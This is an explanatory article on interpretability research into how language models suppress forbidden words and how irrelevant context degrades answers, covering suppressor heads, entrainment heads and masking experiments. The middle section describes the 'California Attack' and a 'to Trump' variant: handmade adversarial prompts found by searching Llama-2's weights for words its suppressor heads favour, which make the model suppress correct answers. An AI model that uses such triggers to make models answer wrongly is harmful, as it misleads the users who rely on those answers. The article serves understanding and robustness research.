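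Late in the project, the researchers also discovered that the software library they were using had converted the Llama-2 models incorrectly. The converted models still wrote coherent text, but their logits differed noticeably from the originals. Rerunning the experiments with corrected code gave essentially the same results.

Thirty-five of the 1,057 components match the net suppression of the forbidden word, but the others also affect it. Some of them make the word more likely, which offsets part of the suppression. A complete explanation would also have to cover how earlier positions and layers prepare the inputs to the 35. Miles Wang raises the more basic possibility that heads and MLPs are the wrong units in which to look for the mechanism.

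### What the strongest heads read and write

The team studied the heads rather than the seven MLPs because there was little earlier work on how to take an MLP apart. For each head's QK circuit, they measured how much attention the head pays to the forbidden word from the last position. For its OV circuit, they calculated an OV suppression score, which measures how much the circuit raises or lowers a word's score in the prediction when the head attends to that word. A negative score means that the head suppresses the word it attends to.

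| Heads | Average attention to the forbidden word | Average OV suppression score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten strongest suppressors | 19.64% | −1.22 |
| All other heads | 0.86% | 0.12 |

As one would expect, the strongest heads on average attend to the forbidden word more than twenty times as much as other heads do, and they suppress the word they attend to. L18H9 is a clear example, with high attention to the forbidden word and an OV circuit that suppresses it.

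L31H27, in the last layer, is also among the most important heads but hardly attends to the forbidden word. Its output must still differ between the two prompts, or it would have no effect in the ranking. It may read the information at another position, after an earlier head has copied it there, much as the Claude Haiku 3.5 head detected a mismatch of countries at the word "a". Or it may promote other answers, which would also lower the log-odds of the forbidden one. Either way, an explanation of L18H9 would not apply to it. The other important heads also varied in both measurements, so the averages in the table do not describe a typical head.

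The effect of a head's OV circuit on a word can also depend on the surrounding text. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) introduces a method that scores heads for suppression from their weights alone, and checks the scores against what the heads output in Pythia 6.9B. The correlation fell from 0.99 without context to 0.72 with it for suppressing names, and from 0.94 to 0.80 for suppressing a country's capital when the head reads the country. The scores are therefore a good way to find candidate heads, but they miss part of what heads do in real text, where earlier layers have already changed the vector that a head reads.

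### What draws their attention

Only the prompt makes "California" forbidden, and in another prompt it might be the answer the user wants. To learn how the heads find the forbidden word, the researchers altered the heads' keys at that word and their queries at the last position.

They first tested whether the heads could work from the tokens alone, and found that earlier layers gradually "enrich" both the keys and the queries, which directs attention to the forbidden word. Explaining a head's attention therefore requires knowing what the earlier layers wrote, and why, as well as the head's own weights.

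Next, they exchanged the queries between the competing and the noncompeting run. If the query encoded that "California" was the forbidden word, then a query from a run that forbade "floor" should have drawn less attention to "California". The exchange made no difference. Changing the position information in the key also made no difference, which rules out a simple rule such as "attend to the word at the end of the instructions".

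The heads attended more to the forbidden word when it was the correct answer than when it was a wrong one. Since the queries were interchangeable, this difference probably comes from the keys. A query built from the Golden Gate Bridge question may match "California" better than "floor" in either run because "California" is the expected answer. That would resemble copy suppression in GPT-2, where head L10H7 attends to a word the model already predicts.

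However, Miles Wang found that some of the heads attended more to particular words or categories, such as countries, which a rule about expected answers does not predict. The researchers also claimed in an early version of the paper that the heads favour correct answers over all other words, but later acknowledged that this was an error. They ended the project without fully explaining even one head. They could identify which word L18H9 reads and what it does to that word, but they had no rule to predict its attention on a new prompt.

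The task may be part of the reason. Llama-2 had probably seen few games like this in training, so it may be reusing heads that developed for other purposes. Each head would respond to something that usually accompanies a forbidden word, and their combined effect could be reliable even though no single head follows the instruction. The researchers concluded that the mechanism looks more like a collection of messy heuristics than an algorithm.

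### Components that push the forbidden word up

Some components instead made the correct answer more likely when it was forbidden. The researchers called them "Waluigi" components, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games. The name alludes to the "Waluigi effect", the writer Cleo Nardo's idea that training a model to have a desirable property also makes it easier to elicit the exact opposite.

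A component counts as a Waluigi component only if it favours the word more in the run that forbids it. An MLP that encodes the fact but adds 3 to the logit of "California" whichever word is forbidden has zero effect, because exchanging its outputs between the runs changes nothing.

One of the researchers behind the copy suppression paper doubted that such components work against the instruction. Like the negative heads in GPT-2, they might only adjust the model's calibration. They might, for example, raise a forbidden word's probability from 0.001% to 0.1% but be unable to make the model say it.

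The objection is plausible, and measuring effects in log-odds strengthens it. A rise in probability from 0.001% to 0.1% multiplies the odds by about a hundred, which in log-odds is about two thirds as large as the average suppression effect. A component could therefore rank as strongly counteracting the instruction without ever changing an answer. But nobody had shown that the Llama-2 components improve calibration. The natural way to settle the question would be to study them on ordinary text, as the copy suppression paper did with L10H7.

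### When the instruction fails

Because of its filters, the forbidden fact dataset cannot show what happens when a prohibition has little effect. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) kept such cases. Rana gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each called for a particular word, and told it not to use that word. When the model chose the most likely next token at each step, it used the forbidden word in 624 of the 2,500 cases. It failed more often when the word was more probable without the instruction. In randomly sampled answers, it used the word 5% of the time when that probability was below 20%, and 44% of the time when it was 80% or more.

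Attention to the forbidden word did not distinguish failures from successes. Among the prompts with the strongest initial preference, the word received an average of 1.1% of the attention in failures and 1.2% in successes. Rana also tested whether the model fails when it attends more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not". The model attended more to the forbidden word in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

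However, these averages include every head and could hide a few heads like L18H9. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that models told to avoid a concept did not attend to it more overall, but a few heads in the middle layers did, most strongly L14H4.

Rana found a clearer difference between the components' outputs. In the last layer, attention lowered the forbidden word's logit and the MLP raised it, whether or not the model obeyed. The table gives the average contributions for prompts with an initial preference of 80% or more.

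| Outcome | Attention, last layer | MLP, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Model avoids the word | −1.2 | +9.7 |
| Model says the word | −0.8 | +12.4 |

In failures, attention suppresses the word by 0.4 logits less, and the MLP promotes it by 2.7 logits more. If Llama-2 works in a similar way, the team may have missed much of the explanation by setting the MLPs aside. Rana also replaced the attention output of one layer at a time with its output from a run without the instruction. This changed the word's probability by at most 10 percentage points, so no single layer's attention accounts for the suppression, which is consistent with the many components found in Llama-2.

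The instruction sometimes made the forbidden word more likely, in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. This happened mostly with words that the model would otherwise have been unlikely to say. Naming a word to forbid it can evidently prime the model to say it, although most failures had other causes. All of these results come from one author, who studied one model and reran every experiment after finding errors in his first version. He did not patch individual heads, so his results do not identify Qwen's counterparts to L18H9.

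### Suppressing a word or promoting another

A model can also avoid a word by making something else more likely. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, looked for both strategies in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The model might promote animals in general and then suppress amphibians, or it might build a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes other animals, such as mammals.

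The researchers found some evidence of both strategies, promoting words that fit the negated phrase and suppressing words related to the concept it rules out. In the middle layers, attention carries information about the negated phrase to the last position. The researchers used the logit lens to list the words that this attention output promoted or suppressed most, and another language model judged whether those words were related to the phrase. When the phrase was "not gases", for example, the output promoted "solid". For more than 80% of prompts, at least one of the ten most promoted words in some layer fitted the negated phrase. For more than 30%, a strongly suppressed word was related to the concept that the prompt ruled out. One match in any of nine layers is a lenient standard, so these percentages are better evidence of the balance between the two strategies than of how well either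 works.

Negating a category is different from forbidding a word, but the result affects how to interpret the Llama-2 ranking. First-order patching gives a negative score both to components that suppress the forbidden word and to those that promote alternatives, while the OV suppression score detects only suppression. Some of the 35 components, perhaps including L31H27, might be promoting alternatives.

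Zhou and colleagues also found heads that cause errors by promoting the wrong word. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer on 95% of ordinary prompts but only 51% of negated ones, and models produced completions such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Adding the negation moved the logits in the right direction in 97% of cases, so the model was processing it. But heads in the later layers then promoted words that commonly go with the concept, whether or not it was negated. When the researchers let these heads attend from the last position only to the first token and the current one, much like forcing them to use an attention sink, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 68%. They chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts, so the improvement would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones.

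## Two added words that make Llama-2 suppress the right answer

The components that stop Llama-2 from saying a forbidden word can also stop it from giving an answer that isn't forbidden. *Forbidden Facts* shows this with the California Attack, which uses two prompts that differ only in the words "from California".

### The two prompts

The first prompt is an ordinary noncompeting one. Its system prompt (the instructions a chat model receives before the user's message) describes an obedient assistant that answers truthfully in one word and may not say "floor". The user's message is the unfinished statement about which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in. The 7-billion-parameter chat model gives "California" a probability of 96.3%.

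The researchers then described the assistant as "an obedient assistant from California" and changed nothing else. The probability of "California" fell to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the most likely answer, although it is a city and is two words long.

They traced part of the error to L27H29, which ranked second among the suppressors they found, behind L18H9. This head tends to attend to "California" even when the prompt forbids a different word, and it lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to. The first prompt does not contain "California", so the head can attend to it only once the two words are added. The mistake is in the QK circuit, which puts weight on a word unrelated to the instruction. The OV circuit then lowers the logit of "California", as it would if that were the forbidden word.

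On most prompts in the forbidden fact task, this rule would be harmless or useful. When "California" appears in the instructions, it is usually the forbidden word. The rule fails when the prompt mentions California for some other reason and California is also the right answer.

This kind of failure is less surprising because swapping the heads' queries between runs had not changed their attention. If the queries don't encode which word the prompt forbids, a head's attention must depend on some other property of the words, which a harmless word may share.

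In his own write-up of *Forbidden Facts*, Miles Wang explains that the attack also needs a forbidden word that the head tends not to attend to, such as "floor". This may be because the softmax makes attention weights sum to one, so a forbidden word that drew a lot of attention would leave less for "California".

GPT-2 began to miss correct answers already in the text only after researchers multiplied the attention of its suppressor heads. Llama-2 makes the same mistake without any change to its weights or attention. The attack is therefore better evidence that suppression can cause errors in normal operation, but a few handmade prompts are not enough to measure how often this happens.

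### How much of the error comes from heads

The log-odds of "California" fall from ln(0.963 / 0.037) = 3.26 in the first prompt to ln(0.177 / 0.823) = −1.54 with the two added words. This is a drop of 4.8 nats (the unit of log-odds when using the natural logarithm), so the odds of "California" fell by a factor of about 120.

For comparison, forbidding the right answer outright divided its odds by about 1,100 on average, which is 7.0 nats. Measured this way, an irrelevant remark about where the assistant comes from had about two thirds of the effect of an explicit prohibition. (This compares one chosen prompt with an average over thousands, so it gives only a sense of scale.)

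To find out which components were responsible, the researchers ran the prompt with the added words but restored some components' outputs to what they had been without those words.

| Prompt and restored components | Probability of "California" | Log-odds | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without "from California" | 96.3% | 3.26 | – |
| With "from California", nothing restored | 17.7% | −1.54 | 0% |
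| Top suppressor head restored | 37.3% | −0.52 | 21% |
| Top three heads restored | 59.9% | 0.40 | 40% |
| Top three heads and four MLPs restored | 94.3% | 2.81 | 91% |

Restoring three heads brings back 54% of the lost probability but only 40% of the lost log-odds, so the heads look more important when measured by probability alone.

Restoring the four MLPs as well recovers another 2.4 nats, which is half of the whole drop and more than the 1.9 nats recovered by the three heads together. The heads therefore explain only part of the error. The exact split could change if the researchers restored the MLPs first, since components are only roughly independent, but the MLPs' share is too large to treat as a minor correction.

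Still, attention must be involved at the start, because information about a word in the system prompt can reach an MLP at the end of the prompt only through attention heads. These may be heads other than the three the researchers restored. The MLPs may then lower the logit of "California" further, or they may raise that of "San Francisco", which a mention of California could easily make more likely. Direct logit attribution could show which of these happens.

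It is also unclear which head accounts for the first 21%. *Forbidden Facts* does not say whether the "top" head in this experiment is L18H9, which came first in the general ranking, or L27H29. Miles Wang writes that the top suppressor head was the one that favoured "California", which suggests L27H29. He also reports that removing this head alone made "California" the most likely answer again. That is consistent with a probability of 37.3% if no other answer was more likely.

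The model preferred "San Francisco" to the right answer, but it may not have given "San Francisco" a high probability. The right answer's fall to 17.7% left 82.3% for all other answers together, and "San Francisco" could have come first with only slightly more than 17.7%. Even a narrow preference would come out as a flat statement, because the prompt limits the model to one word and leaves it no room to hedge.

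### A search for words the heads favour

To choose which words to add, the researchers exhaustively searched the model's embedding vectors, which represent tokens before the first layer, for those that the suppressor heads would attend to most. They then used the results to write the adversarial prompts by hand.

In the early version of the paper, the researchers instead described the attack as exploiting the heads' supposed preference for correct answers, a claim they later withdrew.

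If the heads attended to correct answers in general, adding "from Texas" should make the model fail on questions whose answer is Texas, and the same should hold for any other answer. If a head instead attends to particular words, the attack should work only for those words, and someone has to look them up for each model. The search could only suggest candidates, because earlier layers change a token's vector before it reaches a head in layer 27, so the researchers still had to test the words in real prompts.

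Miles Wang found a second attack by starting from the OV circuits instead. He applied a head's OV matrix to the whole vocabulary to see which words the head would lower the most. This led him to describe the assistant as an assistant "to Trump". Llama-2 normally answers "Trump" when asked who the 45th president of the United States was, but with these two words added, its top answer was "Great", which isn't a name but may echo Trump's slogan.

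The "from California" attack also works on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 when the prompt forbids "table". The first result is therefore less likely to be an accident of one set of weights, since two models of different sizes fail on nearly the same prompt. However, the models belong to the same family and had similar training.

### "San Francisco" or "Bay"

On a copy of the 7-billion-parameter model hosted by the company Replicate, the attack produced "Bay" instead of "San Francisco". The researchers could not get their own copy to match the hosted one, and suspected that the two systems assembled the prompt slightly differently.

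Their best explanation for the wrong answers is that the model outputs the answer that had ranked second. On their own copy, "San Francisco" already ranked second before they added "from California", so, like "Naples" in the Colosseum example, it would rank first once "California" had dropped far enough. "Bay" may have ranked second on the hosted copy.

The explanation is incomplete. When the prompt forbade "cat" instead of "floor", the hosted copy answered "San Francisco" rather than "Bay". Swapping the irrelevant forbidden word may have changed the runner-up or what the heads and MLPs did, but nobody has checked which. The researchers describe these attacks as quite finicky, and a rule based only on L27H29 and the word it responds to most would not have predicted this difference.

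It is less strange that both wrong answers relate to California. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* reports that models told to avoid a concept tended to produce outputs close to it in meaning. A question about the Golden Gate Bridge already makes answers related to California likely, so suppressing the right one is almost enough to make the model give another.

### Larger and newer models

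The researchers could not find a California Attack for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, or for ChatGPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Miles Wang took the result for the 70-billion-parameter model as a sign that heuristics become more robust as models grow. The researchers thought larger models might use cleaner circuits.

This is weak evidence, as the researchers partly concede. They did not try hard to attack the 70-billion-parameter model, which needed several expensive graphics processors and was poorly supported by their software. They had no access to the internals of the two OpenAI models. On the smallest model, they had found the attack by searching the weights for words that particular heads favoured. Without such a search, a failed attempt mostly shows that prompts designed for a different model do not carry over. One commenter suggested storing the large model's weights at lower precision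 so that it fits on one processor, searching for an attack there, and then confirming it on the full model.

No one seems to have published a replication of the attack on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest studies examine related failures, and they bear mainly on whether suppression in newer models is also spread over many components and whether larger models are less affected by stray words.

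In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) told models not to mention a word and then added distracting text. They disabled the attention heads of Llama-3-8B one at a time and measured how the forbidden word's probability changed. About 30% of the heads suppressed the word, about 27% made it more likely, and the rest had little effect. Typically, 15 to 20 heads produced at least 80% of the increase in the word's probability. As in Llama-2, a minority of heads produces most of the effect and some heads counteract it. But Mann and colleagues measured the increase mainly against the word's probability after a very long distraction, so part of it may reflect only that the prompt had just mentioned the word.

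A later analysis attributes a large role to the MLPs, as in the California Attack. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 arrived at an answer other than "Madrid" when asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Some heads attended less to "Spain", which weakened the retrieval of "Madrid", and MLP neurons promoted a favoured alternative such as "Paris". Restoring five heads to their behaviour without the "not" moved the preference only 21.4% of the way back to the original answer. The Llama-2 figures don't separate these two effects, weakening the original answer and promoting an alternative.

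Their results also offer some evidence that size helps. Among questions that a model had first answered correctly, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 changed its answer under negation 39% of the time, the 12-billion-parameter version 47% and the 27-billion-parameter version 63%. Anthropic's much newer Claude Sonnet 5 did so only 60% of the time. These models suppressed too little, whereas Llama-2 under attack suppresses too much, so a model could improve on one problem without improving on the other.

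*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) offers a closer comparison for stray words, using a method that finds misleading words in a prompt and suppresses their influence on the model. Average accuracy rose by 3.9 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3.5 and by 1.4 for the 9-billion-parameter version. For Gemma-3, it rose by 1.5 points at 12 billion parameters and 1.1 at 27 billion. The suppressed words were mostly connectives, pronouns, determiners and negations. The larger model in each family gained less, which would be expected if it resists stray words better, but it still lost some accuracy to them. These averages don't show whether a suppressor head caused the errors.

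### Does the behaviour have a short explanation?

The attack led the researchers to suggest that word suppression in Llama-2 might be computationally irreducible, the scientist Stephen Wolfram's term for systems whose behaviour one can predict only by simulating them in full. If so, nobody could reduce the mechanism to a few rules that a person could follow.

They argue that an explanation must be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model actually does. A faithful explanation of word suppression would have to cover both the California Attack and the cases where suppression works. The attack depends on odd details, such as one head's tendency to attend to one word. An explanation that covered all such details would probably be long, so a simple and faithful one may not exist.

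The researchers call this a conjecture. They say it would be hard to prove because doing so would be roughly equivalent to computing the mechanism's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces it, and no general method can do that. They also found no attack on the larger models, which they acknowledge is evidence against their view.

A commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same result. The researchers had used what they learned from studying the heads to correctly predict that a harmless phrase would make the model fail, so they seem to have understood the mechanism.

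One of the researchers replied that the attack owed less to insight than the early version of the paper had implied, since the team had found the words by exhaustive search. He also thought that a full account would have to identify every case where the attack works and every case where it fails. He considered "understanding" too vague a goal for interpretability projects and preferred something more definite, though he admitted that "faithful" is not precise either. For instance, it is unclear whether a model run with lower-precision arithmetic counts as a faithful description of the original.

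The commenter has a point, because nobody reading the prompt would expect "from California" to stop the model from correctly naming the state the Golden Gate Bridge is in. Knowing what a few heads read and write was enough for the researchers to produce this failure, and they undid most of it by restoring seven components. This knowledge was useful even though they also ran a search, because they had to know which heads to search and what those heads would do to a word they read. But it let them predict the direction of the change, not its size or the word that would replace "California", and the top head accounts for only about a fifth of the drop.

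The argument for irreducibility is weaker. Strange errors can have simple causes. In the small models with skip-trigrams, the false phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" follow from a single product of two functions, and describing that product accounts for both the errors and the successes. An incomplete explanation can also be useful. A one-sentence account of copy suppression in GPT-2's head L10H7 reproduces 77% of the head's effect. Whether the remainder matters depends on the explanation's purpose, and irreducibility in Wolfram's sense has little bearing on approximate predictions.

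The team may also have failed to find a simple account because of its methods, especially as it had left the MLPs unexplained. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) reported a similar failure in the same month, in *Fact Finding*. They tried to work out neuron by neuron how a model recalls facts, but could not explain the mechanism. One of them later called the results fairly negative and recommended other approaches, such as transcoders, which imitate an MLP using parts that are easier to interpret. His recommendation was to change the units of analysis, which leaves open whether a short explanation exists.

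Researchers could narrow this disagreement with an experiment. They could take the words that each suppressor head favours, pair them with many questions that those words answer, and write down in advance how much each added phrase should lower the log-odds. If a rule of a few lines predicted most of the variation on new questions, the commenter would be largely right. If nearly every question needed its own exception, even after the analysis included the MLPs, the conjecture would have much better support than one example can give it.

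## Irrelevant sentences that pull attention from the question

The California Attack worked because researchers had searched Llama-2's weights for words that its suppressor heads favoured. But most prompts contain irrelevant text that nobody chose for its effect. For instance, a chatbot that searches a document store before answering adds what it finds to the prompt, and some of it is irrelevant to the question. Such text can make a model more likely to repeat irrelevant words and can lower the logit of the right answer. Researchers have traced both effects to small sets of attention heads.

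### Words become more likely once they have appeared

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that language models raise the logit of any word that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. They call this contextual entrainment. Unlike copying by induction heads, entrainment needs no repeated cue.

The researchers used facts from 15 relations, such as countries and their capitals. They put a short context before each question and compared the logits with those for the question alone. For "What color are mangoes on the inside?", a related context was "On the inside, bananas are white", an irrelevant one was "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", and a random one was the single word "Promotion". The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B. In these examples, the "context word" is "white", "Ottawa" and "Promotion", respectively.

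| Context | Context word, logit | Context word, probability | Right answer, logit | Right answer, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | +4.08 | 0.5% → 3% | +0.75 | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant | +4.92 | 0.01% → 0.25% | −1.23 | 38% → 35% |
| Random | +4.01 | 0.03% → 0.35% | −1.17 | 38% → 34% |

An unrelated word starts with such a low probability that it usually remains an unlikely answer even after its logit rises by four or five. A related word is more likely to displace the correct answer. For example, when the prompt first stated that Iraq is on the continent of Asia, the model answered that Greece is in Asia too.

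Related contexts still helped on average, probably because they show what kind of answer the question needs. Llama's most likely continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football" when the prompt stood alone. When a sentence about Russian in Russia came before it, the most likely continuation was "Spanish".

False contexts, such as "On the inside, bananas are green", raised the false word's logit more than true contexts raised the true word's in all five models tested. The question was still about mangoes, so the false sentence did not contradict the answer, unlike in the iPhone prompts given to GPT-2. The false word started with a lower logit, however, and still ended below the true word, so its larger rise doesn't necessarily make it more likely to displace the correct answer.

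Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found that entrainment in larger models was stronger for random words but weaker for false answers stated in the prompt. In Cerebras-GPT, a family of models from 2023, the boost to a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97 logits between 111 million and 13 billion parameters, while the boost to a false answer fell from 9.69 to 2.30. The Pythia models showed the same two trends.

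### Learning which heads to switch off

Testing heads one at a time can miss those that work together or replace one another. Niu and colleagues instead searched for a whole set at once, using differentiable masking. This method gives each head a switch that multiplies the head's output by 1 or 0, then learns which switches to turn off while the model's weights stay fixed.

The difficulty is that training works by small adjustments, and a switch can only jump between two values. The method therefore gives each head h an adjustable number l(h) and computes:

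s(h) = σ((l(h) + noise) / τ)

switch(h) = 1 if s(h) > 1/2, and 0 otherwise

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and τ controls how sharply it does so. The random noise makes the search try different combinations. The model runs with the hard switch, but the training program calculates its adjustments to l(h) as if the switch were the smooth value s(h). It tries to minimize:

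loss = logit(context word) − logit(right answer) + λ × (share of heads switched off)

The first two terms reward a wider lead for the right answer. The last term, weighted by λ, discourages switching off more heads than necessary.

For questions about capitals, the search chose 36 of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads. On questions not used in the search, the right answer's logit was 10.76 higher than the context word's without a context and 7.69 higher with one. Switching off the 36 heads increased the lead with the context to 13.20, which is wider than the lead without a context. This isn't surprising, because the loss keeps falling as the lead widens, even after the distraction is gone.

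Adding the context raised the context word's average rank among all possible next tokens from about 1,757th to 38th, and turning off the heads lowered it to 1,290th. But the right answer ranked first on average throughout, so there were almost no errors to fix on these questions. The right answer's lead was much smaller on questions about the inside colour of fruit. It was only 0.97 logits with a context, and rose to 11.16 when the heads for that relation were turned off.

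Turning off the 36 heads did mostly small damage to other abilities. The average score on ten subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, fell from 56.3% to 55.5%, and arithmetic, spelling correction and translation changed little. Niu and colleagues also found little harm to recall of other kinds of facts, but they counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top three, because some questions have several good answers (an apple can be red or green). A landmark, however, is rarely in more than one country, and accuracy at naming that country fell from 72% to 54.5% if only the top answer counts.

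### Shared heads and specialised ones

The number of heads ranged from 30 to 110 depending on the relation, and Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a task. Some of that variation may come from the search itself. When they repeated the search for capitals five times, they found 60 to 96 heads each time. Any two runs shared only 32% to 55% of their combined heads, compared with the 3% to 5% expected by chance.

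Switching off the heads chosen for capitals also helped on other kinds of question. On questions about a country's largest city, it increased the right answer's lead from 8.68 to 13.27 logits, almost as much as switching off the heads chosen for that relation (13.35). It helped less on questions about the inside colour of fruit, raising the lead to 4.59 logits, compared with 11.16 for the heads chosen for that relation.

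Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, repeated the search in the same model with 19 relations, choosing 80 heads each time. Heads chosen from a mixture of all the relations restored 146% of the lost lead, and heads chosen for the tested relation restored 140%. Heads that rarely appeared in the searches restored only 8%. A set chosen for one relation still worked better on that relation than on others. Entrainment therefore seems to depend on a core of heads shared across relations, along with others that matter more for particular relations.

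Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured how much more likely a whole sentence becomes after it has appeared in the prompt. They found shared heads in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In each model, 2% to 4% of the heads were shared, meaning that at least 8 of 16 separate searches had switched them off.

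Switching off the shared set reduced the average rise in log-probability per token from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off random sets of the same size left it at 2.01. Switching off sets chosen for each relation almost eliminated the effect, but it lowered accuracy on questions without a context by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the shared set.

Switching off the shared heads removed almost half the entrainment but recovered less than a quarter of the lost accuracy. A true statement about another subject reduced average accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%, and switching off the heads raised it only to 64.5%. Something besides the promotion of repeated words may be weakening the right answer.

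### Why "Computers are useful" weakens "Berlin"

Niu and colleagues had already found that irrelevant contexts lowered the right answer's own logit by about 1.2. Promoting a rival word lowers the right answer's probability but not its logit, so this drop suggested a second effect. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain the drop. Its main example is "The capital of Germany is", which should continue with "Berlin".

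| Kind of context | Sentence before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Related | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Random word | "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant, short | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| False | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

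In this example, the longer sentence about computers lowers the right answer's logit almost as much as the false claim about Munich does. But a lower logit matters only if the logits of the other candidates fall less. Across all the factual questions, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45 in Llama 3.1 8B, but its lead over the strongest competitor shrank by only 0.28 because the competitor's logit fell too. In Qwen2.5-7B, short irrelevant sentences raised the right answer's logit by 0.52 on average.

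The harm is clearer with irrelevant paragraphs of about 100 tokens, which reduced the lead by 0.73 to 1.26 logits in all five models tested.

Kukreja and colleagues first checked whether the irrelevant sentence makes the model lose information about Germany. MLPs add associated facts to the vector at a subject's position, so the researchers measured how strongly the MLP outputs there favoured words associated with the subject. The irrelevant sentence barely changed this measure. MLPs also added associations at the position of "Computers", so the model processes the irrelevant subject in much the same way.

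Certain middle-layer heads that search for an answer gave 19% to 27% of their attention to an answer stated in a matching sentence, but only about 1% to unrelated text, so they were not simply attending to the wrong sentence.

Even so, the outputs of heads in the middle layers had changed. The researchers took all the heads in the middle third of the network and replaced their outputs at the last position with those from a run on the question alone. In the four models other than Qwen, this recovered 41% to 90% of the lost logit. Blocking these heads' attention from the last position to the irrelevant text raised the logit by at most 0.17. Their outputs must therefore have changed mainly for some other reason, such as what earlier layers had written into the residual stream.

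Replacing so many outputs is a poor fix, though, because it also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of helpful added sentences in those four models.

### What the intrusion heads stop contributing

To find a smaller target, the researchers gave every head an intrusion score:

intrusion score(h) = average over prompts of a(h) × max(0, D₀(h) − D₁(h))

Here a(h) is the share of head h's attention from the last position that goes to the irrelevant text. D₀(h) and D₁(h) are the head's direct contributions to the right answer's logit without and with that text. Suppose a head gives 30% of its attention to the sentence about computers, and its contribution to the logit for "Berlin" falls from 0.5 to 0.2. That prompt adds 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.09 to the average. If the contribution rises, the prompt adds zero. The researchers call the heads with the highest scores intrusion heads.

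By definition, these heads read the irrelevant text and support the right answer less when it is present. The score does not show whether the irrelevant words themselves lower the answer's logit, the way a suppressor head lowers the logit of a word it reads. To find out, the researchers split each head's output into P, the part from the irrelevant text, and U, the part from everything else, mainly the question. The table gives the changes in direct contributions when a short irrelevant sentence is added, summed over 20 intrusion heads in each model.

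| Model | Right answer, total | Right answer, from P | Right answer, from U | Irrelevant words, from P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.06 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.25 | +0.07 | −0.32 | +2.19 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.66 | 0.00 | −0.66 | +1.51 |
| GPT-2 XL | −2.95 | −0.04 | −2.91 | +5.22 |

The information the heads take from the irrelevant sentence about computers makes words like "Computers" more likely and has almost no direct effect on "Berlin". "Berlin" loses support because the heads contribute less from the rest of the prompt.

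The measurements only partly support the idea that the softmax causes this by leaving less attention for the question when heads attend to the irrelevant sentence. In Llama, these heads' attention to the irrelevant sentence rose by 9 percentage points, and 8 of those came from the opening token. In Mistral, it rose by 10 points, all from the opening token. Taking attention from that token usually has little effect, because it is often an attention sink. In Qwen and GPT-2 XL, the words that express the relation, such as "capital of", lost about 9 points, so competition for attention may be a larger part of the cause in those models.

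In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the largest loss came from what the heads read at the last position. Earlier layers had probably changed the vector there in response to the irrelevant sentence, so the heads received less useful information from that vector.

The direct losses are also small in some models. Llama's 20 heads account for 0.06 of an average drop of 1.45 logits. Their indirect effects seem to be larger. When the researchers replaced the complete outputs of the 20 highest-scoring heads with those from the question alone, they recovered 24% of the loss in Llama and 18% in Mistral, compared with 2% and 4% for random heads. (These sets differ slightly from those in the table, which leave out heads that are good at finding answers in helpful text.)

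### Hiding the irrelevant text from a few heads

Replacing a head's output requires a second run on a prompt without the irrelevant text. It is simpler to block the head's attention from the last position to that text, which removes P. The softmax then redistributes the blocked weight over the other positions.

Let a be the share of attention that the head originally gave to the irrelevant text. The other positions together had a weight of 1 − a. Blocking does not change their scores, so their weights keep the same ratios and each is divided by 1 − a. The head's output changes from P + U to U / (1 − a), which gives:

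masked output − original output = U / (1 − a) − (P + U) = −P + (a / (1 − a)) × U

If a head puts 40% of its attention on the irrelevant text, a / (1 − a) is 0.4 / 0.6, so U, the contribution from everything else, grows by two thirds. For example, its attention on "Germany" would rise from 30% to 50%, and the amount U adds to the logit of "Berlin" would rise from 0.6 to 1.0. If the head puts only 10% of its attention on the irrelevant text, U grows by a ninth.

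The formula assumes that the head's inputs stay the same, but masking several heads can change the inputs to later heads. The mask also cannot restore information missing from U. It strengthens whatever U contains, including any errors.

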